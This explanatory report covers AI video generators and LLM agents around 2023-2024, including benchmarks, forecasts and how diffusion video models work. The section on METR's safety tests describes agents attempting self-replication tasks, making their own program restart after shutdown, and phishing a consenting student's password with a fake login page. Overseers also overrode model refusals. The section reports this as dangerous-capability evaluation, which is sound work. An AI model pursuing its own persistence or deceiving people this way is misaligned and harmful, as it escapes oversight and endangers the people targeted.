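# AI video generation and autonomous agents: what was expected of 2024, what drove their progress, and the risks they brought

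## What are AI video generators and LLM agents, and what could they do in 2023?

An AI video generator, or video model, is a neural network that produces video from a written description, an image, sound or other video. An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works toward a goal by choosing an action, receiving the result, and choosing again until it finishes the task or abandons it. Both were new and unreliable at the end of 2023, when many researchers, journalists and investors named them as the areas of AI most likely to advance in 2024.

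The user types a request, or prompt, and the video model generates a clip. Moore (2024), in *Why 2023 Was AI Video's Breakout Year*, gave four products the prompt "Snow falling on a city street, photorealistic", and each generated a short clip of a street.

An LLM is a neural network that has learned to predict text. A system that does this well enough can also answer questions, write code and choose what to do next. Because an LLM produces only text, an agent combines it with ordinary software, called the scaffold, which carries out the commands the LLM writes and sends back the results. If a program crashes whenever someone opens an empty file, a chatbot can suggest a cause, but an agent can open the program's files, find the faulty lines, rewrite them, run the program's tests, read the error message and try again. An agent could in principle also book a holiday, which the Stanford AI Index's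 *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual survey of the field, lists among the possible uses of agents.

People mentioned AI video generators and LLM agents together because each extended a product the public already knew. Video generators produced moving clips where image generators produced single pictures, and agents took actions where chatbots only answered questions. In both cases developers mostly built onto the older model, so a better image generator or LLM could also lead to better video or agents. Both technologies also faced a similar difficulty, because a clip has to stay right for dozens of frames and an agent for dozens of steps, while a picture has to come out right only once.

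### Video: three or four seconds at a time

Attempts to turn text into video go back to 2017, but the early systems managed only simple subjects such as moving digits or a few human actions (Singer, Polyak et al., *Make-A-Video*, 2022). Better results came with diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. In April 2022, *Video Diffusion Models* presented the method's first results on video, with some promising clips from text. Meta's Make-A-Video followed in September.

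Its design shows how closely video generation depended on image generation. The web holds billions of pictures with captions, but nobody had a collection of captioned videos on that scale. Singer and colleagues therefore used 2.3 billion captioned images to teach their system what things look like and what people call them, and about 20 million uncaptioned video clips to teach it how things move. To make a clip, one network produced 16 frames of only 64 by 64 pixels, a second added frames in between to make 76, and further networks enlarged each frame to 768 by 768. At 24 frames a second, the usual rate for cinema film, 76 frames last about three seconds.

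Make-A-Video was a research model. According to Moore, the public had no text-to-video models at the start of 2023 and dozens of products a year later. The survey tracked 21 of them, including Runway (whose model was Gen-2), Pika, Genmo and Stable Video Diffusion. Many began as bots on the chat service Discord, so start-ups didn't have to build their own websites.

Most of these products made clips of 3 to 4 seconds, in which shapes warped and characters changed from frame to frame. A person might walk down a street for the first half of a clip, then melt into the ground. Motion often failed to match the prompt, and users commonly had to generate a clip several times and then crop or edit it. To make a longer video, they had to stitch short clips together, which took dozens and sometimes hundreds of prompts. Companies kept the clips short partly because they could not guarantee consistency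 beyond a few seconds.

Moore is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, so the survey's claims of a "breakout year" and "millions of users" deserve some skepticism. Its list of defects is more credible because it runs against the firm's interest, and the Stanford AI Index likewise described most methods of the time as limited to short, low-resolution video.

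The public products lagged behind the best research. Google, Meta and ByteDance published papers and demonstration clips in 2023 but did not release the models, which Moore attributed to slow decision-making and worries about law, safety and copyright. Meta's Emu Video, for example, generates a still image from the text, then a video from the image and the text together. Meta's researchers asked people to compare its clips with those of eight other systems, including Gen-2 and Pika. A majority preferred Emu Video to each of the eight for both picture quality and faithfulness to the prompt, according to results reproduced in the Stanford AI Index. Because Meta was evaluating its own model, the comparison is weak evidence for the size of its lead, but anyone who judged the field by the apps available that December would still have underrated it.

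### Agents: a goal in place of a question

Public interest in agents rose sharply within three weeks in spring 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest LLM, on March 14. Toran Richards published AutoGPT on March 30, and Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI on April 2. Both programs were scaffolds around GPT-4. *Igniting Language Intelligence* (2023), a survey of such systems, lists BabyAGI as an autonomous task manager with short-term and long-term memory.

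AutoGPT appealed to people because they could state a goal once and leave the rest to the program. It wrote its own next instruction and picked its own tools, while ChatGPT answered one message at a time and users had to switch on the right plug-ins by hand before it could browse the web or read a file. Anyone could download AutoGPT's code for free and try it, which made handing a whole project to a machine suddenly seem close.

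In practice, the agents often got stuck. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents on the same general plan and recorded what went wrong in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The agents kept repeating failing commands, and for one of the four, more than half of the unfinished tasks ended in such a loop. They made up results, such as the names and email addresses of a company's employees. They misread error messages, blaming a password when the fault was in their own code. Some could split a job among helper agents but left out the login details the helpers needed.

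Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often agents fail, which anecdotes like these do not show. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems with each other and, in many cases, with people. *WebArena*, *GAIA* and *SWE-bench*, all from the second half of 2023, became standard references.

| Benchmark | What it tests | People | Best system in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (July 2023) | 812 errands on working copies of websites | 78.24% | 14.41% (agent with GPT-4) |
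| SWE-bench (October 2023) | 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from Python software | No separate score: people had already resolved every one | 1.96% (Claude 2), or 4.8% when given the right files |
| GAIA (November 2023) | 466 everyday questions for an assistant, many of which need web searches or files | 92% | 15% (GPT-4 with plug-ins that the researchers chose) |

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built their own online shop, discussion forum, software-development site and store-management system and filled them with data from real ones. In one task, the agent had to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on a map, and write the route into a project file. A program then checked whether the file had the right content, regardless of the steps the agent had taken. The human figure comes from five computer science students,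 who tried a sample of 170 tasks and averaged just under two minutes per task. About half of their failures were slips, such as giving a customer's name without the email address.

GPT-4 failed in a different way, by giving up too readily. Some of the errands were deliberately impossible, and the instructions told the agent to stop if it met one, but GPT-4 also gave up on 54.9% of the possible ones. When Zhou and colleagues removed that one-line instruction, its success rate rose by almost a quarter, from 11.70% to 14.41%. Scores from this period therefore reflect the instructions and the scaffold as well as the model.

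The questions in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) are tedious but not hard for a person. A typical one asks how many patients enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. The researchers sorted the questions into three levels by the number of steps and tools they require. GPT-4 with plug-ins correctly answered 30.3% at the first level, 9.7% at the second and none at the third. These scores are a generous estimate of what the system could do, because the researchers picked the plug-ins for each question themselves.

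Mialon and colleagues also ran AutoGPT, which chose its own tools. It scored 14.4% on GAIA's first level and 0.4% on the second, where GPT-4 without tools scored 2.6%. It was also slower than a person, taking 7.6 minutes on an easy question against 6.8. They suspected that AutoGPT's settings were partly to blame, but on this evidence the most famous agent of 2023 got little or no benefit from its autonomy. The gap between agents and people narrowed quickly afterwards, and the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded an agent at 64.8% on GAIA's public questions.

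Scores were lowest on *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), but it tested single attempts by LLMs rather than agents. Each model received a problem report and a selection of files from the software, and had to write a correction without running anything. The programs averaged 438,000 lines of code, of which the human fix had changed about 33. A keyword search chose the files, and with a mid-sized selection it missed every relevant file in almost half the cases. But even when given exactly the files that the human programmers had edited, Anthropic's Claude 2 solved only 4.8% of the problems. The 2023 results showed how little an LLM could repair in a single attempt, but left open how much repeated trying and testing would help.

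Some results from the same year looked much better. The Stanford AI Index said that agents could master the video game Minecraft and deal effectively with tasks such as online shopping. Its main example was Voyager, a GPT-4 agent that collected 3.3 times as many different items in Minecraft as earlier systems had. The claim about shopping is hard to reconcile with the results from WebArena, which included a shop among its test sites. Minecraft is probably an easier test because it has no fixed end and a player who fails can usually try something else, whereas an online order with the wrong address is a failure.

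### One of the first safety tests

An AI agent acting without supervision might do damage. Kinniment and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, built their four agents to find out how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation". An agent with that ability could earn money, buy computing power, install copies of itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan failed, so it would be hard to limit what it went on to do. Part of the team's work had already appeared in OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-4 in March 2023.

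Two of the agents used the released version of GPT-4, one used a pre-release version, and one used Anthropic's Claude. Each agent attempted twelve tasks, once each, while a human overseer watched and intercepted any message to a real person. When a model refused a task as unethical, the overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence of agreement, because the test was meant to measure the agents' ability rather than their willingness.

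All four agents found a password in a computer's files. Two placed a phone call through an online service, and two looked up a vote count on Wikipedia. One listed the BBC's ten most-read articles of the day. That makes nine successes in 48 attempts. No agent managed any of the other eight tasks:

- set up a Bitcoin wallet
- count the dogs in a picture
- identify two new employees of a company and find their email addresses
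- install an open language model on a rented server
- write a new language-model agent
- make the agent's own program restart automatically after a shutdown
- obtain a student's university password with a deceptive email (the student had agreed to take part)
- retrain a language model to handle longer texts

The agent attempting the deceptive email took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, wrote a flattering invitation based on that research, and produced an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page. It then tried to put the page online but got stuck repeatedly clicking the wrong part of a hosting company's website. The agent that had to make itself restart issued a command that would have shut it down if its real program had been running on that machine.

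Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate on their own. This conclusion is fairly well supported, since the agents failed most of the tasks, which the researchers considered easier than replication. The differences between the four agents are much less meaningful, because each agent attempted each task only once.

They did not extend this reassurance to later systems, because better scaffolds, further training or larger models could each change the result. They had already seen a hint of this when the released GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than the earlier version. They wrote that, without similar checks during training, their tests offered no good assurance about a next generation of models trained with perhaps a hundred times the effective computing power.

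## Who expected video and agents to advance in 2024, and why?

Journalists, academics, investors and founders of AI companies began publishing forecasts for 2024 in October 2023. Most picked out either video or agents. Of the forecasters discussed here, only Cade Metz, who covers technology for The New York Times, clearly expected companies to deliver both video tools for the public and more reliable agents in 2024.

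### What the forecasters expected

*State of AI Report 2023*, an annual review by Nathan Benaich (2023), an investor at Air Street Capital, made ten predictions for the next twelve months. One was that "self-improving AI agents crush SOTA in a complex environment", where SOTA (state of the art) means the best published result. Benaich's examples of such an environment were a big-budget video game, the use of software tools, and science. The predictions closest to video were more modest. *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year* (Perrigo, 2023) lists two of them: a Hollywood-grade production would use generative AI for visual effects, and a generative AI media company would be investigated over misuse in the US election.

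*What to Expect in AI in 2024* (2023), published on December 8 by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, collected predictions from seven scholars. James Landay, a computer scientist and the institute's vice-director, expected "big new multimodal models, particularly in video generation", and therefore more deepfakes, in which real people appear to say things they never said. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, expected AI to go beyond the typed exchanges of 2023, with agents that would make reservations, plan trips and connect to other services. Two weeks later, Semafor's *Generative AI will move from hype to actually being helpful* (2023) also predicted agents that complete multistep tasks across several applications, though only "in some scenarios".

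The best-known forecast about video appeared on January 4, in MIT Technology Review's *What's next for AI in 2024* (2024). Will Douglas Heaven wrote that generative AI's "second wave" would be video, after the still images of 2022. Melissa Heikkilä contributed two more of the magazine's four trends: customised chatbots, which people with no coding skills could make from models such as GPT-4, and election disinformation, which she expected to be everywhere. In Slovakia, deepfakes of a party leader threatening to raise the price of beer had already spread during an election campaign. The fourth trend was robots that can do many tasks. Agents were not on the list. Customised chatbots came closest, but Heikkilä's example was a chatbot that writes property listings, not one that carries out tasks such as booking a holiday.

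Metz's article followed within days, and the Hawaii Tribune-Herald also ran the full text as *Robots learn, chatbots visualize*. Metz wrote that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Runway would probably let people generate videos that year. He also wrote that AI companies were about to unveil more reliable agents, which might record expenses in an accounting program or log someone's vacation days. GZERO Media's *AI will get stronger in 2024* presented the arrival of mass-market AI video as the article's main news.

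Runway's co-founder and chief technology officer, Anastasis Germanidis, predicted rapid improvement in the quality, generality and controllability of video models. In *New Tools to Tell New Stories*, he added that by the end of 2024 a "nontrivial percentage" of video on the internet would use such models "in some capacity". He also expected more tools for automating the repetitive parts of AI research, such as debugging a model's code.

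### Forecasts with probabilities

None of these people said how likely they thought their predictions were. The best source of likelihood estimates is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In October 2023, they estimated when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, with about 250 estimates for each task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year, whether or not it chose to.

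Several of the tasks would require an agent. The combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments, from scratch and without further human input. It gave the same odds for downloading an open language model and training it further until it scored better on a benchmark. The researchers were therefore less optimistic about agents than Benaich or Metz, although the tasks they considered were harder than logging vacation days. The closest of the 39 tasks to generating video from text was to watch a short video of a place and then produce a realistic video of it from a very different angle, which the researchers thought more likely than not within ten years.

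These numbers are rough. Half the respondents estimated the probability that machines would outperform people at every task by given years, and the other half estimated the year when that probability would reach given levels. The first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. The expected dates also shifted between surveys. They moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks between 2022 and 2023, but in the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported that they were later than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that could be compared.

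One betting market on video concerned a much harder goal. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked on Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money, whether an AI could turn a prompt into a high-quality, full-length film by early 2028. His example was a 120-minute crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars, more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film. The price of a "yes" bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability.

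In February 2024 OpenAI previewed Sora, a video model that could make clips of up to a minute. The price rose from about 30% to about 40%, as Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024). It had fallen over the preceding months, and he didn't know why, so part of the rise may have reversed that drop. Forecasters on another site, Metaculus, expected feature films by 2030. Alexander sketched a crude method in which GPT-4 would write a plot and split it into a hundred one-minute scenes, and Sora would generate each scene. This would not have worked in 2024, but he thought it needed incremental improvement rather than a breakthrough.

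The estimate did not keep rising. Manifold traders put the chance at 38% in May 2025 and 32% in June 2026, according to *Markets by Scott Alexander*. The estimate also depended heavily on the words "high-quality". A companion market on Manifold, which required a film only as good as famously bad ones such as *The Room*, stood at 68% in September 2024.

### The reasons they gave

Heaven argued that video was likely to follow still images, because photorealistic image generators had reached the public in 2022 and soon become commonplace. Developers were building video models on top of image models, so this is a reasonably good argument that video would improve. It is a poor guide to when, because the history of still images doesn't show how long a model would need to learn consistency between frames.

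He also noted that Runway was releasing new versions of its tools every few months. That shows effort, but Gen-2 still made clips only a few seconds long. Metz made the stronger argument that the companies had already built prototypes. If so, they could release video tools to the public without any new discovery. It was still unclear whether they would, because legal and safety worries had held the largest companies back in 2023.

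Observers disagreed on how good the products already were. Heaven thought Gen-2's best clips were not far off what the animation studio Pixar might put out. Moore, the venture investor, wrote the same month that a Pixar-level short film made from prompts was still far away. Both could be right, since Heaven was judging the best few seconds of video and Moore was considering a whole film.

Norvig expected video eventually because at some point there would be enough computing power to train on it as well as on text and pictures. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues also rated computing highly. When asked to imagine that various inputs to AI had been half as large over the past decade, they thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, ahead of less data, less funding, less effort by researchers or weaker algorithms. But the five estimates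 were fairly close together, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

More computing power was also not certain to arrive in 2024. In the same Stanford article, the bioengineering professor Russ Altman feared a worldwide shortage of GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs. Perrigo reported that a shortage had strengthened the largest technology companies, which already had data centres and cash. That was a reason to expect more from Google or Meta and less from the start-ups behind most of the video products then on sale.

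Heikkilä expected customised chatbots because companies that had spent heavily on generative AI would have to prove that they could make money from it. This is a good reason to expect product launches, but a company under pressure may also launch something that doesn't work well. Benaich found that consumer AI products were struggling to keep their users, and a customer who has given up on a chatbot may not come back for an agent.

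Metz based the forecast for agents on an expected improvement in "reasoning", meaning the ability to solve a problem through a series of steps. An LLM that could do this for a mathematics problem could perhaps do it for a task on a website. Metz acknowledged that leading scientists disagreed about whether LLMs reason at all or only repeat patterns from their training data, and that existing agents failed entirely on more complex tasks. The benchmarks of 2023 supported the point about agents. The case for agents in 2024 therefore depended on unfinished work at the labs that outsiders could not yet test.

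### Who stood to gain?

Many of the most confident statements came from people with a commercial interest in AI. Metz's article opens with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promising "a leap forward that no one expected", and James Manyika of Google agreeing. David Luan, who ran Adept, a start-up building agents, called rapid progress "inevitable" and said people should be able to delegate any tedious computer work to an agent. All four people Metz quoted by name worked for AI companies. Germanidis was forecasting demand for his own company's product, and Benaich and Moore worked for firms that invest in start-ups.

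Such people also know more than outsiders about unreleased work, so their forecasts deserve some weight. Benaich's State of AI Report counts 53% of its 59 graded predictions since 2018 as correct, or 66% with partial credit, although its publisher does the grading. The survey was probably less exposed to commercial bias, because researchers in industry were much less likely than others to respond. Norvig, writing as a Stanford fellow, was the only individual forecaster who expected video to take longer.

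### The doubts at the time

Norvig expected only "steps towards multimedia" in 2024 and wrote that it would take more than one year. Moore found no consensus among researchers and founders about when video would have its "ChatGPT moment". Moore compared the state of AI video to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released almost four years before ChatGPT.

Part of the disagreement was about whether diffusion, the method behind the video models of the time, could ever produce long, coherent clips. Moore described two camps. One thought video models would need a 3D engine, the software that video games use to store the shape and position of every object and draw the scene from any angle. A diffusion model has no such store. It generates frames that are meant to fit together, which would explain why a person in a clip could sink into the pavement and why it was so hard to get the same scene from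 a second camera position. The other camp thought a model could learn all this from enough good video, without anyone building in the geometry.

Good video was also scarce, which was a problem for the second camp in particular. YouTube and TikTok hold enormous amounts of video, but without the descriptions that link words to what happens on screen, and Moore suspected that cat clips and influencers' apologies were overrepresented. Film studios had better material, including long scenes shot from several angles with scripts attached, but might not license it. Norvig was more hopeful about unlabelled footage. Cameras that run all day record events that nobody chose to film, and he thought models that learned from this footage would understand the world better. Researchers had already partly got round the shortage in 2022, when Make-A-Video learned motion from uncaptioned clips.

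A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, who held a large bet against the film market, remained doubtful after seeing Sora. The commenter found its picture quality very good but its consistency very bad. Figures walked into the ground and disappeared, and characters changed clothes and hair even in simple scenes. The commenter expected these faults to become far worse in a film with several characters.

Doubts about agents concerned their reliability and security. Heikkilä warned that language models often make things up and are easy to hack, especially when they can browse the web, and that companies had solved neither problem. Most of the predicted agents would need to browse the web.

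### Which forecasts could fail?

MIT Technology Review invited readers to check its predictions in a year. It rated two of its four predictions from the year before as right and one as half right, and said it was too early to judge the fourth. Few of the forecasts for 2024 were precise enough to grade easily. The least precise came from Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, who predicted on the blog of the software company Salesforce that one person would win an Academy Award for making an entire movie, but gave no date, so the prediction can't be proved wrong.

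| Forecast | Deadline | What would show it to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Metz: OpenAI, Google and Meta let people generate video | End of 2024 | The companies release no such tool |
| Norvig: agents make reservations and plan trips | End of 2024 | No available agent can do it, though he set no standard of reliability |
| Benaich: self-improving agents far surpass the best results | October 2024 | Unclear, because the main terms have no definition |
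| Germanidis: a "nontrivial percentage" of online video uses video models | End of 2024 | Almost nothing, without a figure or a way to count |
| Heaven: video is the "second wave" | 2024 | Only a year with little progress or use |
| Manifold: a high-quality film from a prompt | Early 2028 | No such film by then, but "high-quality" is a matter of judgement |

Benaich's prediction is less strict than it looks. Voyager, a Minecraft agent featured in the same report, had beaten earlier systems by a wide margin. It wrote small programs, stored the ones that worked and reused them later. If that counts as self-improvement, a self-improving agent had already far surpassed the best results in a complex environment several months before Benaich predicted it. If the agent had to improve the underlying model, however, the prediction was very bold.

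The survey's forecasts have to be checked as a group. If no AI system can build the payment website by 2028, a 50% forecast was not wrong, since it allowed for that outcome. But if researchers give 50% to many tasks and nearly all become feasible well before the date, they were too cautious.

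## How does a model turn text into video?

Most recent video models use diffusion or a close variant of it, and the text prompt influences every step of generation. They work on a compressed version of the video, called a latent, and use a transformer, the network design behind most LLMs. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the report that accompanied the preview of Sora, outlined this design but left out the model's size and the details of how OpenAI built it. Meta disclosed much more that October in *Movie Gen* (2024), including the dimensions of a video model with 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets.

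Generating a clip takes four steps:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers.
2. The system fills an empty latent with random noise and divides it into tokens, each a small block of space and time.
3. A transformer estimates how to make the tokens less noisy, the system changes them slightly in that direction, and the two repeat this until the noise is gone.
4. A decoder turns the finished latent into ordinary frames.

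### Compressing the video

A 16-second Movie Gen clip has 256 frames of 768 by 768 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes about 453 million numbers, far too many for a transformer to process directly. Engineers therefore first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses a real video into a smaller set of numbers, called a latent, and the decoder rebuilds the video from it. Both networks are trained to make the copy resemble the original, so the latent has to keep most of what a viewer would notice.

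Movie Gen's encoder shrinks the video's height, width and number of frames by a factor of eight each. The transformer then takes in each latent frame as 2-by-2 groups of positions.

| Stage | Dimensions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 256 frames × 768 × 768 pixels × 3 colours | 453 million numbers |
| Latent | 32 × 96 × 96 positions × 16 numbers | 4.7 million numbers |
| Tokens | 32 × 48 × 48 | 73,728 tokens |

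Each token covers an area of 16 by 16 pixels for eight frames, or half a second of this clip. OpenAI calls such blocks "spacetime patches". They let Sora train on videos of any shape and length, and on still images, which count as videos with one frame. To make a video of a given size, the system arranges the noisy patches in a grid of that size.

Compressing time as well as space also reduces flicker. In *CogVideoX*, Yang, Teng and colleagues (2024) compared an autoencoder that handled each frame separately with several that also compressed time. The flicker score, which is the average difference between neighbouring frames, was 93.2 for the frame-by-frame autoencoder and 86.3 for the version they chose. Some of that difference is real motion, so even a video without flicker would score above zero. Training became extremely difficult when they compressed height and width sixteenfold and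 time eightfold.

A compact latent can save a lot of time. In *LTX-2*, HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026) compared their model with Wan 2.2, an open model from Alibaba, by timing one denoising step for 121 frames on the same type of chip. LTX-2 took 1.22 seconds and Wan 2.2 took 22.30, although LTX-2 has more parameters and also generates sound.

### Learning to remove noise

To train the transformer, engineers take the latent of a real clip, add noise to it, and have the network estimate the noise they added. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this exercise could produce high-quality pictures. Applied to a latent, their noising equation is:

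$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

- $z$ is the clean latent.
- $\epsilon$ is the noise, a set of random numbers of the same size as the latent, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
- $t$ is the noise level, a whole number from 1 to 1,000.
- $z_t$ is the noisy latent at that level.
- $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the proportions of the mixture. It is the product of $(1-\beta_s)$ for every level $s$ from 1 to $t$, where $\beta_s$ is the variance of the noise added at level $s$.

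Ho and colleagues raised $\beta_s$ in equal steps from 0.0001 to 0.02. At level 500, the equation multiplies the clean data by about 0.28 and the noise by about 0.96. At level 1,000, it multiplies the clean data by about 0.006.

The training loss measures how wrong the network's estimates are:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $c$ for the encoded prompt, which the original image model did not have. The network's estimate of the noise is $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$. The double bars with the 2 mean the sum of the squared errors, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over training clips, noise levels and random draws of noise. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce $L$.

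To generate a new video, the system starts at level 1,000 with pure noise. It subtracts a scaled part of the estimated noise, adds a little fresh noise, moves down one level and repeats. It can't remove all the noise at once because a very noisy latent could have come from many different videos. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, shows that the best possible estimate is the average of all the noise that could have produced that latent. Subtracting the whole average at once would leave a blurred mixture of many videos. Smaller steps rule out some of the possibilities at a time, until one video remains.

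OpenAI trained Sora to predict the clean patches instead of the noise. The two are mathematically equivalent because, once $z_t$ is known, the noising equation gives $z$ from $\epsilon$ or $\epsilon$ from $z$. They can still work differently in practice. In early experiments, Ho and colleagues got worse pictures when their network predicted the clean data.

### Flow matching

Movie Gen and LTX-2 use a variant called flow matching, which mixes the clean latent and the noise along a straight line:

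$$z_t=t\,z+(1-t)\,\epsilon \qquad\qquad v=z-\epsilon$$

In this version $t$ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the clean latent. The velocity $v$ is the change that leads from the noise to the clean latent. The network's estimate of it is $u_\theta$, and the loss has the same form as before:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert u_\theta(z_t,t,c)-v\rVert^2\,\right]$$

(Meta's version also leaves a tiny trace of noise at the end, which these equations omit.)

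Suppose one number in the latent is 2 and the noise for it is −1. The velocity is then 2 − (−1) = 3. A quarter of the way along, the mixture is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.25. Moving the remaining three quarters of the way at velocity 3 adds 2.25 and gives 2, the clean value. During generation, the clean value doesn't exist yet and the network's estimate changes along the way, so the system moves a short distance, gets a new estimate and moves again.

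In Meta's tests, flow matching gave better results than the usual diffusion losses. One advantage is that its training includes pure noise, which is what the model starts from when it generates a video. The standard diffusion schedule leaves a faint trace of the real clip in even the noisiest training examples, like the 0.006 above, and this mismatch between training and generation matters particularly for video.

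Meta's engineers also found that the first steps largely determine the scene and its motion. They therefore had the model take 25 very short steps, followed by 25 increasingly long ones, and came close to the quality of 250 equal steps.

### Making the video match the prompt

The prompt influences the video through attention, the central operation of a transformer. For each token, attention calculates how relevant every other token is and mixes in information from each in proportion to its relevance. Movie Gen's video tokens draw on the encoded prompt this way in every layer. Meta used three text encoders, one of which works letter by letter and handles words that should appear in the picture, such as those on a shop sign. Yang and colleagues used a single encoder and put the text and video tokens into one sequence.

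Users' prompts are much shorter than the captions used in training. Meta's training captions, written by a language model, average 100 words, while most users type fewer than ten. Meta therefore has an LLM expand the prompt before it reaches the video model, and OpenAI does the same for Sora. However, Meta found that overly elaborate descriptions of motion could introduce visible faults.

Even with a detailed prompt, a model may follow it only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual remedy. During training, they deleted the description (in their case, a label such as a breed of dog) from a random share of the examples, so that the same network learned to estimate noise both with and without it. During generation, the system makes both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

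$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

Here $\tilde\epsilon$ is the estimate the system uses, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, and $w$ is the strength of the guidance. If one number in the estimate is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, then $w=3$ gives 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.9. At $w=0$ the result is 0.6, with no exaggeration.

Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance produced better individual pictures but less variety among them. Guidance also roughly doubles the computation, because each step needs two estimates. Meta used a guidance scale of 7.5 for Movie Gen, though papers define the scale slightly differently.

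### Why longer clips cost so much

In full attention, the model compares every video token with every other one. For Movie Gen's 73,728 tokens, each layer has to process about 5.4 billion pairs at every step. Doubling the clip's length doubles the number of tokens and quadruples the number of pairs. The rest of the network processes each token separately, so its computation only doubles. With Movie Gen's published dimensions, attention makes up roughly 60% of the transformer's arithmetic at 16 seconds, and doubling the length would multiply the total by a little more than three. This factor gets closer to four as clips get longer.

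Sharper pictures take even more computation. Doubling both height and width produces four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many pairs of tokens. Meta's main model therefore generates video at no more than 768 by 768 pixels or an equivalent area, and a smaller model with 7 billion parameters enlarges the result to full high definition. The smaller model works on 14 frames at a time and averages the overlapping parts to hide the joins. LTX-2 likewise generates the composition and motion at about half a megapixel, then adds fine detail in overlapping tiles.

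Much of the computation in full attention may be unnecessary. A transformer layer contains many attention heads, units that run in parallel. *Sparse VideoGen* (2025) found that some heads focus on nearby tokens in the same frame and others on the same position in different frames. Software can speed up generation by skipping most of the other token pairs.

### From a stack of images to a single block

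Many video models of 2023 were image models with extra layers. In *Align your Latents*, Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues (2023) started with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and kept its parameters fixed. Its original layers processed each frame separately. Between those layers, the researchers inserted new ones that combined information across frames, and they trained only the new layers on video. Like Make-A-Video, the design needed less video because it learned from images first. But the image model's decoder, which had never handled video, made the results flicker until the researchers retrained it on video.

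Memory was also limited, so their system first generated a few widely spaced key frames. A second model added three frames between each pair and then three more in each of the new gaps.

Bar-Tal, Chefer and colleagues (2024), in *Lumiere*, gave three reasons why this makes motion inconsistent:

- Key frames are too far apart to pin down fast motion. If a walker's left leg is forward in two of them, the walker may have taken two steps in between, or four.
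- The model that fills the gaps works on one short stretch at a time, so it can settle this question differently in each.
- That model learns from real frames but later receives generated ones, with faults it never met in training, and the errors accumulate.

Their own model generated all 80 frames of a five-second clip together. It was still built on a fixed image model, so a system can generate video without key frames and still use an image model.

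Sora, CogVideoX and Movie Gen treated the whole clip as one block of tokens and used full attention, which lets every token draw on every other. The advantage is clearest when something moves quickly. In the older design, one layer compares positions within a frame, and another compares the same position in different frames. If a person's head moves to the right between two frames, its new position lines up with what was background, so information about the face can reach it only indirectly, through other parts of the picture. With full attention, the tokens for the head in one frame can draw directly on those in the other, wherever they are.

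Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing full attention in CogVideoX with split attention. Early in training, the split version's clips were much less like real video by a standard statistical measure, and its training was prone to collapse. The measure compares clips as a whole, so it doesn't show that steadier objects caused the difference.

*Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) gives more direct evidence. When a model processed more frames together, its attention focused more sharply on the same point from frame to frame. Guiding CogVideoX's generation with the three layers that matched points best raised its subject-consistency score from 0.916 to 0.928, while using the three worst layers left it almost unchanged at 0.915. The gain is small, but it suggests that this matching helps keep objects steady.

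By February 2025, full attention had largely replaced split attention in leading models, according to *Fast Video Generation with Sliding Tile Attention* (2025). But full attention does not guarantee consistency. *GAD* (2026) found that attention is scattered while the latent is still mostly noise, and that it later begins to settle on the right object in other frames, although wrong regions still draw some of it.

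### Generating sound with the picture

Movie Gen adds sound after generating the video, using a separate 13-billion-parameter model that takes the video as input. HaCohen and colleagues argue that generating either one first works poorly, because lip movements depend on the speech, while the way the speech echoes depends on the room in the picture. Their model, LTX-2, generates sound and video together.

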